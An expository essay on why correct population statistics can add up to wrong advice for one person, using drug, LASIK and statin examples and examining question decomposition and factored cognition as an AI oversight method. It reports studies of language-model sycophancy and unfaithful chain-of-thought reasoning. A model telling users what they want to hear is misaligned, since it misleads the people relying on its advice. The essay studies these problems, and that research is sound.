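# When answers about populations do not apply to the person asking

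## How a personal question becomes questions about groups

Population evidence is evidence about groups, such as the average result of a clinical trial or the share of people with some diagnosis who have a heart attack within ten years. Most medical advice and much financial advice rest on it, even though the advice is for one person. Doctors and statisticians were already arguing in the nineteenth century about how to apply evidence about groups to a single patient. The problem takes a new form with AI advisors, because one common way for an AI system to handle a hard question is decomposition. The system splits the question into subquestions, has each one answered separately, often by a worker or model that is given nothing else, and then combines the answers.

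Suppose the asker is a 70-year-old woman with a chronic illness who wants to know whether she should start a new drug for it. No textbook has an entry for her question, but it is usually split into four easier ones: what happens to people with this illness who do nothing, how much the drug changes that, what harm it does and how often, and how she weighs a better chance of recovery against side effects and inconvenience. Only she can answer the last one. The other three are factual, and the answer to each is nearly always a number measured in a group of people.

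Weisenthal (2025), in *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat*, describes much the same split for statins, the drugs that lower cholesterol. Ideally a doctor would know how well off the patient is likely to be under each option, given everything on record about that patient. Trials rarely estimate anything so detailed, probably because they would need too many people, so doctors take a shortcut. They get the size of the drug's effect from a trial and the patient's baseline risk (the probability of the bad outcome if the patient does nothing) from another source, and they prescribe if the drug works and the risk is high. Weisenthal acknowledges that the shortcut can fail, because side effects also matter, patients differ in what they will tolerate, and the drug may work better at some ages than others.

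### Three kinds of effect

A question about one woman leads to questions about groups because of how a drug's effect on her is defined. Y(1) is her outcome if she takes the drug, and Y(0) is her outcome if she does not, with recovery counted as 1 and continued illness as 0. Statisticians call these her two potential outcomes. She wants to know the individual effect, which is the difference between them, Y(1) − Y(0). It is 1 if she recovers only with the drug, −1 if she recovers only without it, and 0 if the drug makes no difference.

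Nobody will ever observe a drug's effect on a particular patient, because she either takes the drug or doesn't, and the other outcome never happens. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. His example is a ten-year-old who spends a year on a new arithmetic course. Her school can record her test score at the end, but not the score she would have had after a year of the old course.

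Holland saw two ways around the problem. One is to assume that things stay as they were. A person who flicks a switch and sees the light come on will say that the switch did it, on the assumption that the room would otherwise have stayed dark. The assumption is reasonable for a lamp in good order and shaky for one that was already flickering. Illnesses flicker a good deal. The other way is statistical, and it relies on a small piece of algebra. The average of the differences equals the difference of the averages:

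E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)],

where E stands for the average over a population. The left side involves both outcomes of each person. The right side does not, so researchers can estimate one term from people who took the drug and the other from different people who did not. If a coin toss decides who gets the drug, the two sets of people differ only by chance, and the subtraction gives an honest estimate of the average effect.

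This method replaces the individual effect the asker wanted to know with an average effect. Holland wrote that the average is useful to an education director who has to choose one reading program for a whole state, but that for a single person in a population where effects vary widely, it may be "irrelevant, no matter how carefully we estimate it." The average equals each person's effect only if the effect is the same for everyone. Researchers can test that assumption only in part, by splitting the population into groups and checking whether their average effects match.

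The conditional average effect, E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x], is the average effect among people whose recorded traits X, such as age, diagnosis or blood pressure, have the values x. It is more specific to the asker than the overall average but still describes a group. Writers on machine learning have nonetheless often called it an "individual treatment effect." *On the Distinction Between "Conditional Average Treatment Effects" and "Individual Treatment Effects"* (Vegetabile, 2021) objects to this label and gives a constructed example. The effect on each person is 1 + x + z, where x is a recorded trait and z is an unrecorded one with a much wider spread. If z tends to fall as x rises, in just the right proportion, the average effect among people with any given x is exactly 1. The treatment therefore looks equally good for everyone, but the individual effects vary widely and, with Vegetabile's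 numbers, are negative for about 36 percent of people. A larger study would not help, because the estimate of the conditional average was already correct.

### Seeing and doing

The subquestion about people who do nothing is easy to misread. It can mean how many people recover among those who happen not to be taking the drug, or how many would recover if this asker, and people like her, went without it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes the first kind of quantity as P(y|x), the probability of outcome y among cases where an observer sees x, and the second as P(y|do(x)), the probability of y when somebody steps in and sets x. According to Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, nobody can work out the second from passive observation alone, however large the data. For example, a shop's records of sales on high-price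 days may not predict its sales if it doubles the price tomorrow, because the shop had reasons for raising the price on those days that may not apply tomorrow.

The two can even rank treatments in opposite orders. Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, work through a clinic with two treatments, A and B, whose doctors give A to the oldest fifth of patients and B to everyone else. Recovery depends on youth. Under A the youngest 40 percent of patients would recover, and under B a somewhat smaller share, say the youngest 30 percent. Anyone reading the clinic's records finds that no patient on A recovered, since all of them were old, while 37.5 percent of those on B did. B looks far better. But if the clinic gave everybody A, 40 percent would recover, and if it gave everybody B, 30 percent would. (For the oldest patients, incidentally, the choice makes no difference at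 all.)

Medical risk calculators often have this problem. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) applies the equations from PREDICT, a New Zealand study of more than 400,000 people, to a woman who smokes and takes medication for blood pressure. Her estimated risk of cardiovascular disease over five years was 11 percent. Changing only the entry for medication to "no" lowered the estimate to 8 percent, but that is not a reason for her to stop taking it. The estimate probably dropped because people on the medication had a history of high blood pressure, which the equations leave out and which raises risk whatever they take now. In another of the paper's cases, a model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. Those patients had done well because hospitals treated them intensively, so a doctor who sent them home because of the rating would have removed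 the cause of the good results.

Making the model more accurate does not solve this problem. If a group of patients received poor care in the past, an accurate model will predict poor outcomes for them. If doctors then withhold a scarce treatment because of that prediction, they help to make it come true. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) describes this pattern formally.

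A randomized trial removes the confusion because a coin toss decides who gets the treatment, regardless of how ill they are. But an advisor who relies only on good trials can still give the wrong advice to the person asking.

### Correct answers that add up to bad advice

Suppose the evidence on the 70-year-old woman's drug comes from a large, flawless randomized trial. Without the drug, half of patients recover, whatever their age. The drug raises the recovery rate by 10 percentage points in people under 60 and lowers it by 6 points in people over 60. Three quarters of the patients in the trial were under 60.

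| Patients | Share of the trial | Recover without the drug | Recover with it | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | 75% | 50% | 60% | +10 points |
| Over 60 | 25% | 50% | 44% | −6 points |
| Everyone | 100% | 50% | 56% | +6 points |

The bottom line, 6, is a weighted average (0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 6). The investigators correctly state this figure in the first paragraph of their report.

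When the question is split, the worker asked about doing nothing answers that half of patients recover. The worker asked about the drug looks up the trial and answers that it raises recovery by 6 percentage points. Suppose the side effects are mild and the asker says she cares about recovery above all. Together, the answers give her a 56 percent chance of recovery with the drug and 50 percent without it, so the advice is to take it. But she is over 60, and in that age group the recovery rate with the drug is 44 percent. If a hundred people her age follow the advice, about 44 of them will recover, compared with 50 without the drug.

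The workers don't seem to be at fault. The question "How much does the drug raise recovery?" has a correct answer, 6 points. "How much does it raise recovery in people over 60?" has a different correct answer, which a worker could have given if asked. But to ask it, whoever wrote the subquestions had to suspect, before any answers came back, that age was an effect modifier, meaning a trait that the effect varies with.

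Asking workers to report every subgroup routinely would help less than it seems to. Trial reports do compare subgroups one trait at a time, such as men with women, or people with diabetes with people without it. But according to *Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs*, a review of methods for finding such differences, these comparisons are very prone to both false alarms and misses. Guidelines therefore tell investigators to examine only a few subgroups and to interpret the results with caution. A careful worker who found a bad result in a quarter of the patients might well still report the overall figure, and in many real trials that would be right. According to *Using Group Data for Individual Patients* (Kent, van Klaveren and colleagues, 2020), evidence-based medicine has traditionally based its forecasts for one patient on the whole trial population, partly because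 the usual subgroup analyses have well-known weaknesses.

### Three gaps between the group and the asker

The age example is simple because the problem comes from a single trait. In practice, a correct finding about a group can fail to apply to the person asking in three separate ways.

She may belong to a different group from the one whose number she received, or to several groups whose numbers conflict. The woman of 70 is over 60, but she is also a woman, a patient with this illness and perhaps a smoker, and each of these groups has its own average. When a group's frequency is used as the probability for a single case, philosophers call that group the reference class, and they have no agreed rule for choosing it. Randomization doesn't settle the choice either. In a second constructed case from Vegetabile, the treatment helps more the further a person is from the average on one trait, and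 less the further they are from the average on another. For a person who is two units from the average on both, the same perfect trial gives correct conditional average effects of 5 given the first trait alone, −1 given the second alone, and 2 given both.

The effect may also differ outside the group that researchers studied. If the investigators had tested the drug in a town where three quarters of the patients were over 60, they would have found an average loss of 2 points. Both trials would be right, because the average depends on who enrolled. With these effects, it is positive only when more than 37.5 percent of the patients are under 60. Applying an effect found in one population to another, which statisticians call transport, requires assumptions about how the populations differ, and those assumptions can fail even when the populations look alike. *Personalization of Large Foundation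 Models for Health Interventions* (Konigorski, Vedder and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Chekroud and colleagues on predicting how patients with schizophrenia respond to treatment. The models predicted well within the trial that supplied their data but no better than chance in other trials with the same treatments and similar patients.

People within a group differ, even when researchers have studied the right group directly. The loss of 6 points among people over 60 is an average. It could mean that the drug prevents recovery in 6 patients out of 100 and does nothing for the rest. Or it could mean that 20 recover because of the drug while 26 fail to recover because of it, in which case it would be very useful to know who the 20 are. The trial can't distinguish these cases, because the recovery rates are the same in both and each patient is observed either with the drug or without it. Austin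 Bradford Hill, a pioneer of clinical trials, wrote in 1952 that a trial's results show "a group reaction" and that a doctor can rarely predict from them exactly what a treatment will do for a particular patient. Fuller (2020), in *Epidemiological Evidence*, quotes the remark and thinks the difficulty is still unresolved. He illustrates it with a chart that doctors show to patients who are considering a statin. Of 100 low-risk people, 3 will have a heart attack within ten years without the drug and 2 with it. The patient wants to know whether she is the one person whose heart attack the drug would prevent, but she can't learn that from the chart.

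Fuller argues that a group's average is a fair guide to one patient when individual risks cluster tightly around it, and a poor one when they are spread out or fall into separate clumps. Fuller adds that doctors seldom know which is the case. That seems right, and it limits what the drug example can establish. The example shows that correct answers can add up to harmful advice, but not how often they do. When a drug helps nearly everybody by about the same amount, the trial average is an excellent basis for advising a stranger.

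Konigorski and colleagues propose three conditions, any one of which would let an AI model trained on population data give one patient the best recommendation. The first is that the treatment works for everyone all the time, which they consider rare. The second is that it always works for everyone in a certain situation, and the model has enough information to recognize that situation. The third is that the model has enough information about the patient and the circumstances, and has learned which treatment is best for every combination of the two. Builders of medical AI hope to meet the third condition, and whether they can depends largely on how much information is enough. In Vegetabile's first case, the model would need the trait z, which nobody recorded.

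### Why checking each step misses the error

Some researchers in AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what people want, have proposed decomposition, or breaking large questions into smaller ones, as a safeguard. Andreas Stuhlmüller, the founder of the research group Ought, explained the idea in a talk with the example of someone who wants to know whether to have laser eye surgery. The available experts, human or machine, try only to maximize the score the asker gives their answers, and the asker can't tell a good answer from one that just sounds good. But the asker can tell which of two summaries of a clinical trial is better by looking at the trial. If every large question breaks down into questions of about that size, a person can reward good answers to the small questions and combine them to answer the large one. The wider research program is called factored cognition.

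Suppose someone checks the advice to the woman of 70 in this way. They find the 6 points in the trial report and pass that step, then check and pass the recovery rate without the drug and the list of side effects. The split was a bad one, because a good one would have included the subquestion "Does this average apply to a woman of 70?" But a person who checks the listed steps one at a time has no particular reason to notice that one is missing.

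Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute worry about a similar problem. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that AI agents could produce safety research in which each result is correct but the overall verdict is badly wrong. They call these aggregation-level failures. The mechanism they describe is different, because the results share hidden assumptions. Their uncertainties are therefore correlated, and anyone who combines them as if they were independent ends up overconfident. In the drug example, the advice would be no better even if the trial average were exact.

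An experiment with people and a small language model provides some direct evidence that subquestions go missing. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini split difficult test items into subtasks, almost nine per item on average. The model answered the subtasks where its confidence was high, people answered the others, and the model combined the results. This raised accuracy by 25 percentage points on questions about long reading passages, but not at all on three sets of items where the task was to detect deception. For those items, the model had split up the topic of the conversation, such as gardening advice, and never created a subtask for checking whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. The experiment covered fewer than 200 items and only one way of splitting them, and the researchers suggest that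 instructions that keep the purpose of the task in view might work better.

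## Should I have laser eye surgery? Workers who cannot see the asker

Stuhlmüller used laser eye surgery to explain how people could check the answer to a large question piece by piece, but called it a challenging starting point for experiments, so Ought began with something simpler. The demonstration in the talk was about Project Habakkuk, a British plan in the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier out of ice and wood pulp. Participants who had not read the Wikipedia article on it had to choose between an answer from someone trying to be accurate and one from someone trying to fool them. More subjective questions, including the one about eye surgery, were to come later. A Wikipedia article contains everything needed to answer a question about it, whereas deciding whether someone should have eye surgery also requires evidence from that person's eyes.

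### A tree of fifteen-minute tasks

Ought's *Factored Cognition*, a page from a tutorial for programmers, says the tasks in factored cognition should be "small and mostly independent." Ought had described the process in a 2018 presentation. A person receives a question in a workspace and can either answer it or ask subquestions. Each subquestion goes to a different person in a new workspace, who has the same choice, so the questions form a tree. A budget limits the size of the tree. Each person works for perhaps fifteen minutes and sees only the question and the answers to any subquestions they asked. The answers pass back up the tree until the person at the top can answer the original question.

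The time limit and the isolation are there for safety. Developers usually train AI systems on results, so nobody directly observes or controls the reasoning behind them. If a system instead imitates small steps that people have written down, a bad outcome can only come from a series of steps that people endorsed. Because no worker stays long enough to build private knowledge, the written record contains everything that passed from one step to the next. Ought said this was far from a guarantee of good behavior but a much better place to start.

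A tree like this would be too slow to use. If each question leads to two others, n levels need on the order of 2ⁿ workers. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who sat on Ought's board, had proposed a way around this called iterated amplification. In the amplification step, a person answers questions with the help of several assistants. In the distillation step, developers train a faster model to give the answers the whole team would have given. Copies of that model then become the assistants, and the cycle repeats. After n rounds, a handful of fast models would approximate a tree of 2ⁿ people, if each round of training preserved what the team did. Ought acknowledged that the machine learning of 2018 could not do this in rich domains.

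One reader of the presentation asked why anyone would use the tree if the trained model copies only the tree's final answers, since a few experts talking normally could produce those answers more easily. That seems right for questions that a few experts can answer. The tree is for harder questions, where a person can divide up the work and combine the results but could not do all of it.

Workers in this design could see more than the fifteen-minute limit suggests. A whole novel is too long to paste into a question about why its hero crashed the car, so Ought let questions contain pointers to larger objects, which workers could open to see what was inside. Similarly, a subquestion about dry eyes after surgery could contain a pointer to the patient's record, and the worker could look up whatever seemed relevant.

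A worker can open a pointer only if the question contains one. Someone who writes "How often do people get dry eyes after laser surgery?" has left out the pointer to the patient's record, and the worker who receives the question cannot know that there is a patient. Ought mentioned clarifying questions as a possible addition to the design. These would help with an obviously incomplete question, but this one looks complete.

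### Average answers about other people's eyes

The most common form of the surgery is LASIK, in which a surgeon uses a laser to reshape the cornea, the clear front of the eye. US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) staff wrote in Review of Cornea & Contact Lenses that Americans had about 600,000 of these operations in 2015. Most patients were satisfied, but the FDA had received reports of dryness and glare so severe that they interfered with daily life. In 2009 it had begun a joint project with the National Eye Institute and the Department of Defense to study the problem. According to Optometry Times' *Quality of life after LASIK*, the project aimed to find out what percentage of patients have trouble with their usual activities after surgery, and which patients are likely to.

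The project led to two studies called PROWL, in which patients filled in the same detailed questionnaire before and after surgery. *Symptoms and Satisfaction of Patients*, the main report, covers 262 active-duty US Navy personnel in PROWL-1 and 312 civilians in PROWL-2. The average age was 29 in the Navy group and 32 in the civilian group.

Suppose the asker is a nearsighted 30-year-old bus driver whose eyes feel comfortable and who sees no halos around lights at night. An advisor could split his question into the six questions below. The figures on satisfaction and symptoms come from the main report, and those on eyesight come from *FDA releases LASIK patient survey, warns of large numbers of dissatisfied patients*, an article by the European Society of Cataract and Refractive Surgeons (ESCRS).

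| Subquestion, as the worker receives it | Answer | What it depends on in the asker |
|---|---|---|
| How well do people see after LASIK? | Over 95% see 20/20 without glasses, using both eyes, at three months; 1 of 484 lost two lines on the eye chart | Prescription, age, health of the eyes |
| How many people are dissatisfied? | 1–4% with their vision, 1–2% with the surgery | Expectations, symptoms before surgery |
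| Does LASIK make halos and glare more common? | No, they are less common afterward | Visual symptoms before surgery |
| Does LASIK make dry eye more common? | No, it is less common afterward | Dryness before surgery |
| Who can have the operation? | People with suitable eyes | Shape and thickness of the cornea, stability of the prescription |
| Is it worth the cost and risk? | Only the asker can say | Preferences, work, money |

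Every factual answer in the table is correct, and together they make a strong case for surgery, but most of them describe people other than the asker. All the participants had the operation, so a surgeon had presumably examined their eyes and found them suitable. Many surgeons would turn away a person with very thin corneas, but a worker who didn't know about the corneas would give that person the same reassuring 1 to 4 percent. Few of the participants had reached their forties, when most people start to need reading glasses whether or not they have had their distance vision corrected.

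The answers about symptoms are the most misleading for the bus driver. In PROWL-1, 43 percent reported new visual symptoms after surgery, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 31 to 55 percent. An interval that wide implies that the percentage was based on about 65 of the 262 participants, presumably those who had no visual symptoms before surgery. Similarly, of the participants across both studies whose dry eye scores were normal before surgery, about 28 percent had at least mild symptoms of dry eye three months later.

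A symptom can become rarer overall even though many people newly develop it. Suppose that 50 of 100 patients have dry eyes before surgery. Afterward 20 of those 50 are free of symptoms, while 14 of the other 50, or 28 percent, have developed them. The total falls from 50 to 44. A worker who reports that dry eye became less common is right, but the risk for someone with comfortable eyes has gone from 0 to 28 percent. For someone whose eyes were already dry, the chance of still having symptoms is 60 percent, so the surgery looks like a possible improvement. (Apart from the 28 percent, these numbers are invented. But Guttman Krader reports that in PROWL-1 symptoms did improve more often than they worsened or newly appeared.)

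A better subquestion would have been "How common is dry eye three months after LASIK among people who had none before?" The same report contained the answer. But as with age in the drug example, someone first had to suspect that the trait mattered.

Even the 28 percent is not quite the effect of surgery on people like him, because PROWL compared patients with their earlier selves, which assumes their eyes would otherwise have stayed the same. Dryness comes and goes, so some people with a normal score would have had a worse one three months later without surgery. Some of those who improved may have done so because they stopped wearing contact lenses.

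### Judging a film review without reading it

Ought (2020) tested how well people can judge an argument when each person sees only one step of it. An expert read a whole film review by Roger Ebert, wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, and argued for the claim with subclaims and short quotations. Another expert picked quotations that undermined the argument. Each judge then saw a single step, such as one subclaim with its quotations, and estimated how likely it was to be true. At least four judges rated each step, and Ought accepted a claim only if all its steps passed.

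The analysis covered 49 arguments and 2,722 judgments. Judges who saw a claim with no argument did no better than chance. When the arguments had two levels, with about four steps each, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only 1 of the 25 false ones, for an accuracy of 69 percent. But Ought chose the cutoffs after seeing the data, and accuracy fell to 59 percent with one other plausible setting. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step. The results suggest that people can catch some bad arguments this way, but 49 arguments are too few to establish how many.

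Some of the mistakes resemble the one about dry eyes. One was the false claim that a film featured a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the characters "rich kids" and "brats," which sounds like teenagers. The full review makes clear that the reviewer meant immature adults, since it mentions that one of them is a college graduate. Ought writes this as P(S | q) > 0.6 and P(S | q, t) < 0.1, where S is the claim, q the quotation and t the full text. It was reasonable for a judge who saw only q to think S was likely, just as it is reasonable for a worker who sees only "LASIK patients" to give the figure for LASIK patients.

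In another case, the claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims covered the film's politics and the reviewer's excitement that the film was spreading, but no evidence connected the two. The reviewer was actually excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The opposing expert could reply only with quotations, which cannot show that evidence is missing. Ought's researchers read through nine false claims that had passed and concluded that judges had overlooked missing evidence in eight.

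### Language models in separate rooms

Ought later moved from people to language models. In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) worked on Elicit, the organization's AI research assistant. One of Elicit's tasks was to determine from a clinical trial report whether the trial had used a placebo and, if so, what it was. The existing method selected the paragraph that looked most relevant and had a model answer from that alone. It was right about whether there was a placebo in 71 percent of 48 trials, and it described the placebo correctly in 25 percent of 20. The researchers found that every mistake about whether there was a placebo occurred because the method had missed the clearest passage on the subject.

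Their new version put the question to every paragraph separately and pooled the answers, which raised the first figure to 98 percent. For the placebo descriptions, it ranked the paragraphs and gave the model several of the best ones, which raised the second figure to 65 percent. The new version had more steps, but it seems to have worked mainly because the model no longer depended on a single paragraph. The first task was also easier than it looks. A simple search for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" scored 94 percent on it, but only 10 percent on the descriptions.

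On another task, the model had to report how well the patients in each treatment group of a trial had kept to their treatment. The old method often selected a paragraph on the right topic but about the wrong group. The researchers could find and correct such mistakes because they had the right answers to compare with, which the bus driver's advisor does not have.

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, then directly tested how isolation affects a model's reasoning. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), they compared two methods on 1,200 multiple-choice questions. In chain of thought, the model writes out its reasoning in one go before answering. In factored decomposition, it writes subquestions, answers each in a fresh context without the original question, and then uses the results to answer the original question. The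 model got 86.0 percent of the questions right with chain of thought and 81.8 percent with factored decomposition.

Factored decomposition was less accurate, but its reasoning better reflected how the model reached its answer. When the researchers inserted a mistake into the reasoning, the final answer changed 33.6 percent of the time with factored decomposition but only 9.6 percent with chain of thought, which suggests that the answer often did not depend on the chain of thought. When they added a remark in which the user favored a wrong answer, accuracy fell by 21.3 percentage points with chain of thought and by 9.2 with factored decomposition. The model could not defer to the remark when answering a subquestion that did not repeat it.

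Isolation also kept out information that the model needed. Some subquestions made no sense on their own, and the model sometimes asked them again without fixing them. The most telling result comes from a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Users introduced themselves along with their opinions and then asked a related question. With chain of thought, 4.7 percent of answers went against the user's view, and with factored decomposition 14.7 percent did. A model that took no notice of the user's opinion would have scored about 50 percent. This looks like progress, but Radhakrishnan and colleagues think it probably happened because the subquestions failed to pass on the user's views. If the user had mentioned dry eyes instead of an opinion, the same failure would have produced the average patient's answer. (A model can also ignore traits that it does receive,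 a separate problem that comes up later with investment advice.)

Missing context is sometimes easy to spot. In *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning*, Hernández-Gutiérrez, Nikitin and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3, an open model from Meta, split problems repeatedly without passing the original problem down. If the model linked the parts incorrectly, a subproblem could arrive as "Reverse the following list:" with no list after it. The answer would look wrong, and the model could fix it when it combined the parts. When a question about dry eye leaves out the patient, the answer doesn't look wrong, because the question can be answered well without those details.

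The same experiments suggest that splitting is worthwhile only when a problem is long enough. When the task was to join letters from a list of words, and the model had worked examples of that task, splitting did not seem worthwhile for lists of fewer than 20 words. It began to do better than the best alternative somewhere between 20 and 50 words.

### Right parts, wrong whole

A model can have all the information it needs for each part and still combine the answers badly. According to Reppert and colleagues, Press and colleagues named this the compositionality gap in 2022. They found that when a model answered every subquestion correctly, it still got the full question wrong about 40 percent of the time.

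Newer models still make this kind of mistake. In *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026) gave Gemma 3, an open model from Google, questions that required facts from two documents, sometimes in different languages. One question was about the government position of the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. One document names the actress, Shirley Temple, and the other gives her position, chief of protocol. The model had answered both subquestions correctly for up to 18 percent of the questions it got wrong, depending on the language. This figure is not comparable with the 40 percent, because that is a share of the questions whose parts were all answered correctly.

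Meng and colleagues then had the model answer the subquestions in order and combine its answers. On the questions where it had previously failed to combine them, its average score for how closely its wording matched the correct answer rose from 7 to 40 out of 100. So the model could often combine the parts if someone showed it what the parts were. But the subquestions came with the data, and the researchers present the method as a diagnostic tool, not something to deploy. In some of the multilingual tests, the model also got the first subquestion wrong on as many as a third of the questions it answered correctly, so a person checking the steps would have raised a false alarm.

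Giving one model the asker's traits and all the subquestions together would avoid losing the traits, but it may make the answers less accurate. Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, took problems that a model had solved in three out of three attempts and put several into one prompt. With ten science problems at once, the accuracy of Claude Opus 5 fell by about 7 percentage points. Models' reasoning per problem also typically shrank in proportion to k^−0.54, where k is the number of problems, so each of ten problems got a little under 30 percent of the reasoning it would have had alone. The problems that needed the most reasoning were affected most.

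These problems were unrelated, not parts of one question, and the loss was smaller with fewer of them. On the full set of science problems, Claude Opus 5 lost less than one point when it did six at a time. Putting a six-part question in one prompt may therefore do little harm. Still, the result is a reason besides safety to answer a hard subquestion separately.

### Putting the context back

People who check AI-written text for errors have a similar problem. They often break the text into single claims and compare each one with documents, but a claim can lose its meaning when it is separated from the text. *Molecular Facts*, by Gunjal and Durrett (2024), gives the example of a text about Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer, which claims that she won a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. If the claim gives only her name, a document about another Ann Jansson may seem to confirm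 it. The fix is to rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone, in this case by adding "the Swedish footballer."

Gunjal and Durrett tested this on 726 claims about people who share a name with someone else. A program that checked the claims without added context was right 68.7 percent of the time. Three ways of restoring context raised this to between 73.4 and 76.2 percent. The program still accepted most of the claims it should have rejected. It correctly rejected 22 percent of these without added context and 39 percent with the best of the three methods.

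The added details lengthened the average claim from about 8 words to between 10 and 16, depending on the method. A document has to confirm each of these details to support the claim. Many documents about the right Ann Jansson will mention that she played football, but far fewer will give her date of birth. When a long claim fails, it is also harder to tell which part was wrong. Gunjal and Durrett found that the methods they tested added unnecessary details that could cause these problems in 1.7 to 9.6 percent of claims. They advise adding enough to make the meaning clear and, among the wordings that do, choosing the one that the most documents support.

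That advice needs care when the subject is a patient. "The Swedish footballer" identifies the person a claim is about, and any other detail that singled her out would do as well, but "with comfortable eyes" changes the quantity that the worker has to look up. An advisor who preferred the wording with the most studies behind it would drop one trait after another and end up with the average patient. Keeping every trait doesn't work either, because no study has followed enough 30-year-old bus drivers with one particular prescription and corneal thickness. Even restricting the dry-eye figure only to people with normal scores leaves a confidence interval of 19 to 37 percent. The formal conditions in a later section determine which traits a subquestion has to keep.

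Restoring context doesn't always help, even when all the facts are available. Reppert and colleagues had a model add background to each paragraph of a trial report before answering questions about it. Compared with Elicit's original method, accuracy rose from 40 to 65 percent in identifying the experiments and from 55 to 75 percent in identifying the treatment groups, but only from 53 to 54 percent in describing how well patients kept to their treatment. Part of this gain came from a better way of selecting paragraphs, which the researchers also tested alone. Compared with better selection alone, adding background raised accuracy by 10 points for experiments but lowered it by 3 points for treatment groups and 7 points for keeping to treatment. The researchers thought the paragraphs on keeping to treatment were mostly clear already, so the additions just introduced noise.

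### Does splitting a question improve the answer?

*There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is about forecasters who split an event into several conditions, estimate the probability of each and multiply the results. The post quotes a 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, who found that few researchers had compared split forecasts with forecasts of the whole. The successes they list mainly involve extending a series of numbers over time, for example by estimating the trend and the seasonal pattern separately, which is not much like multiplying probabilities. They say many other proposals rest on an "act of faith" that splitting must help, or on the fact that it leaves an audit trail. Splitting can also make a forecast worse, for instance when the parts are less familiar than the whole or when making so many judgments tires people out.

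Critics of the multiplying method argue that it reliably gives probabilities that are too low. If an event needs six conditions and each has a 95 percent chance given the ones before it, the event has a 74 percent chance. A cautious forecaster who says 85 percent each time will get 38 percent. But the post doesn't measure how often forecasters make this mistake, and its author adopted the present title after a commenter pointed out that the evidence against decomposition looked just as weak as the evidence for it. Another commenter thought that some splits help and others don't, and the experiments with language models seem to support this.

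Ought, however, split questions mainly to make a model's reasoning explicit and so easier for people to supervise, which is why its tutorial recommends factored cognition. Reppert and colleagues give the example of long-range forecasts, whose quality depends on the assumptions and evidence behind them. A system that learns only from people's ratings of its forecasts may learn to produce ones that merely look good. On this view, an audit trail is worth having even if accuracy stays the same, and perhaps even if it drops by the four points that Radhakrishnan and colleagues measured.

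The audit trail's usefulness to the bus driver depends on who reads it. In Ought's experiment, judges who saw one step at a time tended to overlook missing evidence, and they would probably approve the dry-eye answer too. The bus driver can read the whole list of subquestions and knows that his eyes are comfortable now, which none of the workers knew, but he may not know that this matters. An eye surgeon who had examined him and read the list would probably know that it does.

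## Should I take a statin? Choosing the group whose risk is mine

The bus driver's advisor went wrong because nobody told the workers that the driver's eyes were comfortable. Advice about statins is less prone to that mistake because doctors usually start with a risk calculator, which requires the patient's age, blood pressure and other traits. But even when all of a patient's traits go into the calculation, different calculators can give very different answers.

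Suppose the person asking is a 60-year-old white man who has never had a heart attack or a stroke. His systolic blood pressure is 135, his total cholesterol is 200 mg/dL, and his HDL ("good") cholesterol is 45. He doesn't smoke, has no diabetes, takes no medication and has healthy kidneys.

### One patient, two risks

An advisor can start with the two numbers that Weisenthal described for statins. A calculator gives the man's baseline risk of a heart attack or stroke within ten years, and trials give the relative reduction, which is the fraction of those events that the drug prevents. Multiplying the two gives the benefit, which the man weighs against side effects and inconvenience.

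American doctors have two official risk calculators: the pooled cohort equations, which date from 2013, and PREVENT, which the American Heart Association introduced in 2023 to replace them. The older equations put this man's risk at about 10 percent, and PREVENT puts it at about 5 percent. That gap is normal, since PREVENT's estimates are roughly 40 to 50 percent lower, according to a summary of the current US cholesterol guideline in Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle (free trial)* (2026). If a statin prevents a quarter of these events, it would lower his risk by about 2.5 percentage points using the older equations, or about 1.25 using PREVENT.

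| | Pooled cohort equations | PREVENT |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year risk without a statin | 10% | 5% |
| Ten-year risk with a statin | 7.5% | 3.75% |
| Benefit | 2.5 points | 1.25 points |
| People who take the drug for each one who avoids an event | 40 | 80 |

Suppose the man says he would take a pill every day for ten years if it spared at least one in 50 people like him. With the older equations he should take the statin, and with PREVENT he shouldn't. (Multiplying the two numbers also assumes that the drug removes the same fraction of risk at every level of risk, which the rules for splitting questions take up later.)

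The calculators differ partly because they were built with data from different people. Ebell (2024) notes in *PREVENT Equations for Assessing Cardiovascular Risk* that studies have found the older equations overestimate risk by as much as 40 percent. PREVENT's developers used records of more than 6 million American adults from 46 studies between 1992 and 2017. They fitted the equations on 25 of the data sets and tested them on the other 21.

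They also use different traits. The American Heart Association's *PREVENT FAQs* shows that the older equations have separate terms for Black and white patients, while PREVENT leaves race out and adds kidney function, body mass index and use of cholesterol-lowering drugs. The association's *PREVENT Equations Quickstart Guide* suggests explaining a result as a number out of 100 "people like this patient." For the older equations, people like this man are white men of his age with his blood pressure and cholesterol. For PREVENT, they are men of any race who also share his kidney function, most of whom lived more recently.

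### A threshold belongs to its calculator

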